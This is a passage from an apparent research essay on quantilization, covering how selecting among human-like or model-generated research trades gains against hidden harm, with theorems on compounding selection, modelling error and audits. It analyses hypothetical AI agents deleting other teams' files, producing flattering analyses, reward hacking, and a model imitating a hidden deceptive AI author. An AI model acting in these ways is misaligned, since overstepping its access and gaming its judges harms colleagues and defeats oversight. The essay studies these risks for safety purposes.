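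*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), a study of how to get safe research out of language models, considers two remedies. The simpler one is to train a model only on text from before AI writing became common. This gives up a lot of useful data, and a base that predates today's AI systems will contain little good research about them.

The developer could instead keep recent text and filter out AI-written text. A model trained this way might learn never to predict AI writing, even though it knows AI systems exist. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be reliable. If any AI text gets past the filter, the model has evidence that such text belongs in its predictions. A capable and hostile AI system could also persuade people to write text that serves its goals, which no filter for machine-written text would catch.

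### Attempts, working records and panels

The base that fits Taylor's theory most closely is the set of all attempts that qualified people make when given the task, including the failures. Every attempt addresses the right question, and a laboratory can estimate both k and the success rate from a random sample.

The obstacle is the time needed to collect human attempts. Carey collected 3,835 demonstrations of the hopping-robot game from two people in around four hours. If each attempt at a research task takes a week, one person would need roughly six years to make the 300 attempts needed to show that a problem affects fewer than about 1% of them, and roughly sixty years to make 3,000.

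The closest thing to such a base is a project that gave many researchers the same problem. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently test each claim on the original data. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34% produced nearly the same numerical result as the original paper.

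This shows how much qualified people can differ on a narrow task. If the 2% who found an opposite effect were wrong and a judge preferred surprising answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could return one of their wrong answers up to 20% of the time. A published paper normally contains one analysis, so readers can't see how much other analyses might differ. Results would probably vary more in open-ended research, which leaves many more choices to the researcher.

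Full working records would add the code people wrote, the commands they ran and the ideas they abandoned. Some harms appear only in these records. For example, an agent that deletes another team's files to make room for an experiment may still report the experiment accurately. The records would also let auditors see whether a researcher tried twenty analyses and reported only the best one.

Published code and data are a poor substitute for records made during the work. Holzmeister and colleagues describe the rate at which published results can be regenerated from authors' own data and code as disappointingly low in many settings. Some journals now employ data editors who run the code before publication, which should help, but even a script that runs correctly leaves out the false starts. Laboratories would therefore have to record new projects from the beginning. They would need the researchers'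 consent, and people who know they are being recorded may behave more carefully than usual. This extra care would lower k, which helps as long as the base consists of the recorded work itself.

A vetted panel is a smaller, more controlled version of the same idea. A laboratory chooses the members, gives them the task, and can forbid AI tools. The human proposals behind the TASTE benchmark resemble what such a panel might produce, although nobody assembled them for this purpose.

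Choosing respected people does not rule out fabrication. If 2% of scientists have fabricated or altered data at some point, a panel of 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. At the Dutch rate of 4.3% for fabrication alone, the chance is nearly 60%. Having the laboratory run the experiments and keep the raw data protects better than screening members, because it leaves a member little opportunity to invent results.

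A panel also allows quantilizing without a model trained on its work. With 50 proposals, the laboratory can have an AI judge rank them and then pick one at random from the top five, which gives q = 0.1. It can't usefully go below q = 1/50, which already means always taking the top-ranked proposal. The AI only ranks the proposals, and people still do all the research. To get research at the speed and cost of a machine, the laboratory would have to train a model on the panel's work, and 50 examples are very few.

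### Asking a model for a good researcher's work

The easiest way to get task-specific samples is to prompt a language model for what a good and capable researcher would write. Hubinger and colleagues treat such a model as a predictor that continues a document as its likely author would. Their basic proposal is to have it predict the most useful work that humans might produce, with AI safety research as their main example. They strongly advise against asking it to predict an AI system's output, because that system might not be safe.

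The results depend heavily on the prompt. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When Hubinger and colleagues presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model began a report that claimed to contain a full solution. The new prompt selected for documents that claim success, which are much more common than successful ones. A prompt that asks for a good and honest researcher has the same weakness, because plenty of people describe themselves that way whether or not it is true.

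Asking for rare ability also makes the author more likely to be a machine. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game played in 1990 was most likely the work of exceptional human players, while one played in 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose machines wrote 5% of the reports on a subject, and the prompt sets a standard that one in 1,000 human reports and one in 50 machine reports meet. Machines then wrote 51% of the reports that meet it. If the prompt sets a stricter standard that only one in a million human reports meets, but one in 50 machine reports still does, machines wrote more than 99.9% of the reports that meet it.

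Another version of GPT-3.5, an early model, may have shown this behaviour. When asked to write about the future of AI, it ended its article by stating that an AI writer had written it. The example is only suggestive, because its developers had trained it further after its initial training on text, which may have made that ending more likely.

The worst case is the one Jermyn warned about, in which the model imitates a deceptive AI. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need to have seen such a system, and only needs to assign some probability to its existence. Probability theory then gives a limit with the same form as Taylor's:

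P(deceptive author | prompt) ≤ P(deceptive author) / P(prompt)

Here P(prompt) is the probability that a document fits the prompt. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to a hidden AI author, and that such an author could satisfy any prompt. If only one in 100,000 human documents fits the prompt, a document that fits is about equally likely to come from a human or a hidden AI. A more demanding prompt makes the hidden AI more likely than a human. Asking for research dated 2050 could raise the probability of a hidden AI author further, because a model may predict that the future will contain more powerful AI systems.

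Selecting among the outputs multiplies the effect of the prompt, just as it multiplies the effect of publication. A designer can avoid having to account for the prompt's effect separately by treating the prompted distribution as the base and auditing it directly, which also catches some of the model's own errors. But paying experts to read 30,000 samples would be expensive, even though generating them would not be. Experts might also miss a document written to deceive them.

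Hubinger and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to limit how much ability a prompt requests. A laboratory can write a series of prompts that request steadily rarer ability, measure how much the answers improve, and stop when they no longer improve, because going further adds risk without any gain. Hubinger and colleagues hope careful prompting could reach the best work that any group of people might do. Beyond that level, they expect a model to predict an AI author almost every time.

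They also suggest labelling training documents with their source and date. A laboratory could then ask the model for the kind of work that contributors to a particular journal or forum published before 2023, rather than for the work of a genius. Because many documents fit that description, the prompt adds little hidden selection, and the designer can leave the choice of better work to a quantilizer with a known q.

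## Research projects that take many steps

The 1/q limit on hidden harm applies to one draw from the base distribution, so it depends on what the designer counts as a draw. A research project takes weeks and involves many linked choices, such as which question to ask, which data to use and which results to report. A quantilizer can select a whole project as one action or select a new action at each step.

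Carey took the whole-project approach in the tests on simulated games. Each action was a complete policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. Selecting at every step is more natural for an AI agent that issues one command after another, but it gives a much weaker guarantee.

### How selection compounds

The probability of a project is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so density ratios also multiply across steps. If an agent selects from the top fraction q at each of T steps, the density ratio of the whole project can reach q^(−T). For 20 steps at q = 0.5, it can reach 2²⁰, or about one million.

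This is the normal result, not a rare worst case. Apart from boundary actions, every step the agent can take is exactly twice as likely as under the base distribution, so nearly every project it produces is about a million times as likely. An agent that merely avoids the worse half of its options at each step therefore samples from about one-millionth of human projects.

To keep the density ratio of a 20-step project at or below 100, which corresponds to an overall q of 0.01, each step needs a q of 0.01^(1/20), or about 0.79. The agent can then discard only about the bottom fifth of its options at each step. With the same limit over the 264 or so commands in a typical HackBench record, it could discard only the bottom 1.7% at each step.

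Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, and human work at each step earns a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Average total score | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10.0 | 1 |
| Discard the bottom fifth at every step | 12.1 | 100 |
| Top 1% of whole projects | 13.4 | 100 |
| Top half at every step | 15.0 | about 1 million |
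| Top tenth at every step | 19.0 | 10²⁰ |

For the same density ratio, selecting whole projects gives a better score than selecting at every step because it can accept a weak step in an otherwise excellent project. A designer might still prefer to select at every step because the scores in the lower rows are much higher and the settings look mild.

Selecting whole projects also helps less as projects get longer, if their steps are independent. In this example, the top 1% of projects score 34% above average. With 2,000 steps, they would score only about 3% above average, because good and bad luck would nearly cancel out. Selection helps more in real research, because one good idea early on can improve everything after it. Citation counts suggest that finished papers differ far more in value than this example implies.

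### When costs simply add up

MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, but Taylor found that quantilizing at every step is acceptable if the games are independent and the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each game. If the base distribution has an average cost of k per game, quantilizing in T games costs at most Tk/q on average, compared with Tk for the base distribution. The number of games doesn't affect this ratio of 1/q, so quantilizing at each of 20 steps with q = 0.5 would at most double the average cost.

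Taylor showed that selecting separately at each step can be much riskier when the costs of the steps don't simply add up. Suppose a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games, the score is the sum of the numbers, and the base distribution is uniform. Selecting from the top eighth in each game separately always gives two numbers above 0.875. If the hidden cost falls only on such pairs, the expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. Selecting from the top eighth of all pairs raises the expected cost only eightfold.

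Taylor's more vivid example is an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program, which could be a hostile AI. The base distribution gives buying and selling a probability of 50% each, so a designer who assumed that the total cost is the sum of the costs of each trade would rate this sequence as at most twice as costly as random trading. Quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce the program, but the example shows that the assumption can hide an enormous harm.

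The same problem arises in ordinary data analysis. Suppose an analysis involves 20 decisions, such as whether to drop outliers, each with two defensible options. At each decision, an honest analyst has about a 50% chance of choosing the option that makes the result look stronger. No single choice does any harm, but choosing the stronger-looking option all 20 times can produce an impressive result from noise. Honest analysts would make all 20 choices that way in about one analysis in a million. If the judge preferred strong results, an agent that took the better-scoring half of the options at every decision would do so in every analysis.

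The steps of a research project are also not independent, because early choices change the risks of later ones. Suppose researchers ask for administrator access to a shared computer in 1% of projects, and 1% of those who get it delete another team's files, which nobody can do without that access. The base rate of deletion is then one in 10,000. If the proxy ranks both choices highest, an agent with q = 0.1 at each step asks for access in 10% of projects and deletes the files in 10% of those, so the overall risk is 1%. An auditor who divided the base rate by q would have predicted at most 0.1%. Selecting whole projects with q = 0.1 would have kept the risk within that limit.

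### Good steps and strange destinations

The general problem, according to one forum answer about quantilizers, is that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile policy. The chain soon reaches situations that no human project would have reached, where Taylor's guarantee no longer applies. The answer adds that curing cancer requires reaching new situations anyway, and that an agent that gets there by moderate steps might have some safety advantage that nobody yet understands. No theorem supports this hope, and the data-analysis example counts against it, because every step in that example is moderate.

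Another forum discussion suggests a more specific version, using chess. The AI plans only a few moves ahead and aims for a position that its user would judge good but would need luck to reach alone. It repeats this throughout the game. Its overall play should be much better than the user's, though worse than an unrestricted chess program's. Because it aims only to satisfy the user's judgement at the end of each short stage, it has no long-term goal of its own.

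A critic in the same discussion objected that people misjudge many of the best chess moves, and later added that the scheme relies heavily on the user's evaluations. In research, those evaluations would be human reviews every week or so. A reviewer could catch an agent that had acquired unusual access, but might approve each week's flattering analysis without noticing the pattern.

### Limiting which states a system reaches

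Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes. These are models in which an agent moves between states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy attaches the hidden cost to states, as a penalty of zero or more that the designer cannot see. The best policy π maximizes

E[R] − η·exp(D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ))

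Here R is the proxy reward, and Z_π is the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps possibly given less weight. The reference policy σ serves as the base distribution, and η is the average hidden cost of the states σ visits. The term exp(D∞) is the largest density ratio, here the largest factor by which the new policy increases the time spent in any state. The formula is therefore a counterpart of the single-choice guarantee, expected score minus k/q.

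This fixes the problem with administrator access. If the largest factor is 10, the agent can spend at most ten times as long as people do in the state where another team's files are gone. The limit doesn't depend on how the agent got there or how many steps it took.

Kosoy proved several properties of the best policy. If later steps lose weight at a constant rate, the policy can depend only on the current state. It generally has to be random, whereas an ordinary maximizer never needs randomness. There is no simple rule such as "sample from the top tenth", because the agent can reach states only through the available actions and so can't give them arbitrary probabilities. An algorithm can still find the policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem.

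The method requires a finite list of states, known probabilities of moving between them, and a known reference policy. Kosoy left unknown dynamics and a learned reference policy to future work. Research fits these requirements poorly, since people run experiments to find out what will happen.

The states must also record everything the harm depends on. If a state contains only the current draft of a paper, you can't tell from it that the author took the flattering option 20 times. Adding the full history solves this, but then each finished project is a separate state, and there are far too many states for the algorithm.

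Experiments support limiting changes in the states a policy reaches over limiting changes in its actions alone. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared penalizing a trained policy for differing from a base policy in its actions with penalizing it for differing in the states and actions it visited. In one task, the policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but pushed patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

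These are the median true rewards with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and both penalties use the chi-squared divergence:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
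| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. Whether the penalty applies to actions or to visited states makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single reply, since the reply is the whole project, but they expect it to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A penalty on visited states is harder to apply because nobody can calculate it exactly, so they trained a second network to estimate it.

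An agent can also judge each step by what it would lead to. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), an agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from a new experience. It learns from the experience only if its current estimate of value rates the behaviour with learning at least as highly as the behaviour without it. This prevented reward hacking in seven simulated tasks without tying the agent to a reference policy. However, the agent first needed examples free of hacking, and the guarantee depends on an accurate value estimate, which research tasks lack.

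### Quantilizing when some rewards are false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study a multi-step setting in which the observed reward is false in some states. Their simplest agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, goes there and stays.

If m of the N states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's long-run loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

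1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

The threshold in the proof is 1 − √(m/N). High rewards are common by assumption, so at least a share √(m/N) of states pass this threshold. At most a share m/N of all states are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most √(m/N). If the agent picks a state that isn't corrupt, it earns at least the threshold. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06, while ordinary reinforcement learners can lose nearly everything under the same conditions. With 10% corrupt, the limit rises to 0.53.

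The assumptions are strong. The agent must be able to reach every state, remain in any state it chooses and never get trapped. Visiting every state once does not affect a long-run average, but in research it would be unacceptable if one of those states were the release of a dangerous method.

Everitt and colleagues also explain that sampling from high-scoring policies can fail when many routes lead to one corrupt state, because most of those policies may get their reward from it. Their more general agent groups policies by the states that supply their reward, and favours policies that draw on many states. Its guarantee is weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. A human base distribution addresses the problem by weighting an exploit according to how often people use it, not how many routes lead to it.

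In a small test on a 25-tile grid, one tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. When the grid also had four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learner averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agent, using the threshold from the formula, averaged 0.765. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.049 at that threshold and 0.378 at a lower one. Quantilizing helped most when several options had high true rewards.

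### The price of complete projects

Selecting among whole projects avoids compounding, but a laboratory has to produce about 1/q complete projects for each one it uses. At q = 0.01, a 20-step project takes about 2,000 steps of work. Discarding the bottom fifth of candidates at every step gives the same limit on hidden cost with about 25 steps of work, but the judge must be able to score unfinished projects.

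Running the extra projects can also do harm. If agents delete other teams' files in a fraction k of projects, running 1/q projects leads to k/q deletions on average, whichever project the laboratory uses, so the expected harm equals Taylor's upper limit. Choosing among finished projects can reduce only the harm from acting on their results, so the laboratory would need to isolate the runs from anything they could damage.

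Simulating the projects would be cheaper and safer, but the simulator has to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Its predictions become part of the proxy objective, so selection favours projects whose results the simulator overestimates.

A compromise that takes less work is to quantilize only the proposal, which might take an agent an hour to write. The agent then carries out the chosen proposal as a person would, with no further selection. Choosing from the top 1% of proposals keeps the density ratio of the whole project at or below 100. Also selecting the best of three write-ups would raise that limit to 300.

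## When the base distribution is learned: ordinary modelling error

A language model trained on human research can supply samples far more cheaply than people can, but it only approximates the distribution of human work. A quantilizer that samples from this learned base distribution (γ̂) makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the model does, so by Taylor's proof its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the model's average cost. But the designer has evidence about k, the average cost of human work, so a guarantee based on k also needs a limit on how far the model's average cost can exceed k.

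### What remains of the bound

Total variation distance (ε) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. If 2% of human papers contain fabrications and ε is 0.01, then at most 3% of the model's papers do. Suppose that no output can cost more than B. In the worst case, the model shifts a probability of ε from harmless outputs to the most harmful ones, which raises the average cost by εB. The bound becomes

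expected hidden cost ≤ (k + εB)/q

Suppose the cost is whether a catastrophe happens, so B is 1. Human work causes one with probability one in a million, ε is 0.001, and the quantilizer samples from the top 1%. With a perfect model, the limit on the probability of catastrophe would be 0.01%. With the learned model it is about 10%, and modelling error accounts for 99.9% of that figure, so imitating safer people would hardly lower it.

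The true cost can reach this limit. In the example of the five draft papers, suppose the model produces draft E, the fabricated one, 2% of the time instead of 1%, and draft A correspondingly less often. At q = 0.2, the expected hidden cost doubles from 1 to 2, which equals the limit. The expected proxy score also rises, from 4.7 to 5.0.

If costs have no upper limit, the guarantee fails entirely. The model might give a small probability to a sixth draft that no researcher would ever write. That draft adds nothing to k, however harmful it is, so measuring human work cannot put a limit on the damage.

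### How accurate the model would have to be

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance ε by √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. To certify an ε of 0.001 this way, a laboratory would need to show that the model's KL error over a whole output is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The KL error of a paper is the sum of the expected errors at each token (a word or piece of a word), so in a 10,000-token paper the average error could be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

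This is stricter than necessary, because Pinsker's inequality covers every set of outputs, while the designer cares only about the harmful outputs. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts and a model does so once in 1,000, the KL divergence between them must be at least about 0.001 nats. So showing a smaller divergence would secure the same 10% limit. This requirement is about 500 times looser than Pinsker's, but it still allows an average error of only 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

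Nobody can measure such an error directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the KL divergence depends on the true probability of each human output, which is unknown. Developers instead measure cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the unpredictability of human writing. If that unpredictability were one nat per token, a perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 10,000 nats on a typical 10,000-token paper. The laboratory would have to detect an excess of 0.001 nats over a baseline it doesn't know.

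A trusted base that is itself a model is an exception. A laboratory might audit a large model, declare it the base, and train a smaller model to copy it. The laboratory can then calculate and compare the probabilities that the two models give to any output. This avoids the measurement problem only for the copy, since the laboratory still needs a reason to trust the original.

### Training penalizes omissions more than additions

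Standard training raises the probability a model gives to human examples. This is equivalent to reducing KL(γ‖γ̂), which averages the log density ratio over things people do. A quantilizer's safety depends more on the opposite direction, KL(γ̂‖γ), which averages over things the model does. The two can differ enormously, as these three imperfect models show. Each matches human work apart from the error described.

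| Model's error | KL(γ‖γ̂), which training reduces | KL(γ̂‖γ) | Limit on the quantilizer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes a kind of paper that makes up 1% of human work | Infinite | 0.01 | 1.01k/q |
| Writes papers nobody would write 1% of the time | 0.01 | Infinite | None from k |
| Writes papers nobody would write 50% of the time | 0.69 | Infinite | None from k |

The first model is almost perfectly safe to quantilize, but its training penalty is infinite. The last model is useless as a trusted base, yet its penalty is only 0.69 nats per paper, or about 0.00007 nats per token for a 10,000-token paper.

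A KL penalty measured against the learned model doesn't solve this problem. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple proof. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but their imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The imitator's training error is only about 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the trusted people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

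Additions of this kind are easy to produce. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) imagines a model trained on a mixture of poems by four-year-olds and articles from a leading mathematics journal. The poems are easier to write convincingly, so if invalid proofs were penalized, the model would do better to write only poems. Training on examples alone imposes no such penalty, so the model may learn the style of the articles without learning to write valid proofs.

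More careful data collection would not remove every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem linking the generation of false statements to the simpler problem of telling true statements from false ones. Where a model can't tell them apart, it will generate errors even if every training document is correct. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

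Research papers are full of details such as references, sample sizes and measured values. An imitator of honest researchers may therefore invent a result that none of them would have invented, and a judge that rewards striking results may rank it highly. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating its training documents, but neither would be much use for new research. Their result also assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. Later training can reduce invention, but it also changes the distribution that the quantilizer samples from.

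The results on usefulness are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues study coverage, which measures how often a human output is at least N times as likely under the human distribution as under the model. They prove that ordinary next-token training tends to keep this rate low, and that in their setting the rate does not rise with output length as KL error can. In a graph-reasoning task, KL error grew in proportion to output length while coverage stayed about the same. A laboratory can therefore hope to find good human-like papers among a reasonable number of samples, though coverage doesn't measure what other papers the samples contain.

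### A condition that would be enough

Taylor's argument survives if the model never makes an output more than M times as likely as people do. In symbols, if γ̂(a) ≤ Mγ(a) for every output a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ Mγ(a)/q

and the expected hidden cost is at most Mk/q. This limit holds even when individual outputs can be arbitrarily costly. A model with an M of 2 would merely double the original limit.

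The condition is much harder to meet for long outputs because token-level errors multiply. If a model made every token in a 10,000-token paper 1% too likely, the whole paper would be about 10⁴³ times too likely. Keeping M at or below 2 in that case would require an error of no more than about 0.007% per token.

A designer could tolerate a few exceptions if costs have an upper limit, B. Let s be the share of its outputs that the model is at least M times as likely to produce as humans are. The model's average cost is then at most Mk + sB, so the quantilizer's is at most (Mk + sB)/q. With k and s both one in a million, M = 10, B = 1 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.11% of the maximum cost. The designer can therefore tolerate moderate errors on ordinary papers if the model very rarely writes something far outside human practice. Chen and colleagues' coverage measure captures the opposite error,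 since it counts human outputs to which the model gives too little probability.

### Errors over long outputs

Theory about imitation does offer some control over additions. Older analyses found that an imitator's loss could grow with the square of the number of steps, because a small early mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations rarely covered. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that training with the usual logarithmic loss can avoid any dependence on length. The result requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range, that model complexity doesn't grow with length, and that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly. Tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory. Results for a small language-generation task mostly did too, although Foster and colleagues describe them as more nuanced.

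The theorem limits the Hellinger distance (h), whose square is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. This measure is symmetric, so it counts additions as well as omissions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the limit for n training examples as

h² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n

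where N is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A short calculation then shows that the model's average hidden cost is at most (√k + h√B)². This is much better than the total-variation bound when harm is rare. If k and h² are both one in a million and B is 1, the model's risk is at most four in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most 0.04%.

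The difficulty is the amount of data required. With a million candidate models and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 34 million human papers on the task. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it requires about 22 quadrillion, because the parameters have so many possible settings. Real networks often learn from far less data than such counting suggests, so these figures aren't evidence that the networks would be dangerous, but a laboratory couldn't use the theorem to certify one.

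The assumption that some candidate model matches human research exactly is also doubtful. A researcher may act on a conversation or laboratory observation that never appears in the written record. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no candidate is exact, ordinary training can multiply the best achievable h² by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Ignoring constants, a best achievable h² of one in a million could become 0.01 for a 10,000-token paper. The limit on the model's risk would then be about 1%, which gives no protection after selection from the top hundredth.

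Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any training method that adds up separate losses for each token. Another method avoids it in principle but needs too much computation to be practical. For one simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

More examples also improve ordinary research quality only slowly. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, mainly study how to convert continuous movements into discrete symbols, but they also summarise the general rates. With n examples, the guaranteed gap between imitator and demonstrator shrinks as 1/n if the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation, but only as 1/√n if the demonstrator's choices vary. Human researchers' choices vary a great deal, so cutting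 this gap tenfold could take a hundred times as many papers.

### Auditing the model instead

Supporters of quantilizing can reasonably reply that the model does not need to match human work if its own average cost is low, which a laboratory can test by sampling from it. The test would cover harms the model learned from people as well as those it added. This also answers a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* who expected an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the statistical penalty from selection.

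A learned model can be safer than the people it imitates. If a harm occurs in one in a million human papers, a training set of 10,000 papers has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. A model that stayed close to those papers might never produce the harm.

The rule of three gives the size of the audit. If the harm rate is r, the chance that m samples are all clean is about e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean samples. Hanneke and colleagues give essentially the same formula for checking a generative model with an oracle that recognises invalid outputs. If the harm rate is below one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most 0.01%, whatever its proxy objective.

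Three million papers could feasibly be generated, but people could not feasibly read them all. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. An AI inspector would be faster but would miss some harms. If it detected only half of the harmful papers, finding none in three million would support an upper limit of two harmful papers per million. If it missed one kind of harm completely, the audit would provide no evidence about how common that kind was, and a proxy judge that also missed it might rank those papers highest.

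A laboratory could read fewer papers by auditing only the quantilizer's selected outputs. To show that their harm rate is below 0.01%, inspectors would have to read 30,000 papers and find no harmful ones, although the model would still have to generate about three million. The result would apply only to the proxy and value of q used in the audit, so the laboratory would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the judge. It could also audit any other random selection method in the same way, which removes much of the reason to prefer a quantilizer.

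Like audits of human papers, both kinds of audit can miss very rare, enormous harms and any danger that an inspector can't recognise.

One advantage of learned models over people is that a laboratory can often calculate how likely a model is to produce a particular output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each of several hundred prompts, they estimated the probability that a model would reveal specified dangerous information. Using the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, they fitted a line to show how the extremes grew with the number of prompts, then extended it to larger samples.

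When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests, the method gave useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled. This could greatly reduce the testing needed to audit for known harms. The forecasts are not guarantees, because they vary with the prompts sampled, and a small sample may miss a different pattern at the extremes. The researchers also had to specify each behaviour before measuring it, so the method doesn't find harms that nobody has thought of.

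### Experiments with learned quantilizers

Carey's 2019 experiments were an early test of quantilizers that had to learn from examples. They used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict a demonstrator's next action, in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy objective | How the maximizer failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
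| Hopper | 3,835 listed | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The Hopper total is uncertain because the paper also says that Carey produced 1,462 of the demonstrations and a student volunteer produced 2,273, which adds up to 3,735. One of the figures is probably a misprint. The methods description gives q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds.

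The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. In pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. The networks apparently failed to reproduce what made the selected games score well, so learning error may have hidden any effect of quantilizing.

Carey notes that the theoretical guarantee might not hold in these tests because the system had only samples from the base distribution and the trained network only approximated the quantilizer. The Hopper tests also departed from the theory because the trained agent could apply forces that no human player could have chosen. Players could push each joint with a force of −1, 0 or 1, but the agent used the average of its predicted forces, which could be 0.3, for example. Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover actions outside the human distribution, although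 this agent was the clearest success.

Carey's method also reverses the order of learning and selection by training only on the best demonstrations. Later selection then no longer multiplies the modelling error by 1/q, but the network has only a fraction q of the data, which for Hopper is about 38 games at q = 1%. Under the Hellinger formula these two effects cancel, so both orders give the same limit on hidden cost.

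Later tests on language models have mostly used best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues use a tuning method to look for the point where more selection stops helping. They note that if the proxy always disagrees with true quality, the best choice is to sample from the reference model without selecting.

These experiments treat the language model as the trusted base, so they measure errors in the proxy but not the gap between γ and γ̂. Programming would be a practical domain for measuring that gap. Researchers could choose a harm that software can detect, such as deleting another user's files, and count how often people cause it. They could then train a model on those people's work and count the same harm in millions of its samples, before and after selection.

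## When the learned model meets new situations

Sampling from a learned model shows auditors how it behaves in the situations they sample. Research keeps creating new situations, and past human work is only indirect evidence of what people would do in them. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must therefore assign some probability to behaviour that people would never show, and that an optimizer can exploit this.

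The paper's first proposition shows only that a policy can match an imitator and still diverge infinitely from the trusted people. Its main theorem explains why this gap is hard to close in new situations.

### The switching program

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Bayesian inference. It considers every computer program that could generate a person's actions, and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the weight, which formalizes the preference for simple explanations. As the imitator observes human actions, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to them. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

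For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, then switches to a policy that earns a nearly perfect score. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Their predictions are identical until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then, however much data the imitator receives.

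Every program has a switching version of this kind. When E first happens, the switching versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

The extra length Δ is the sum of four parts:

- the shortest description of the objective
- the shortest description of the event E
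- a number that lets the program recognise when it has found a good enough policy
- a small constant for the remaining code.

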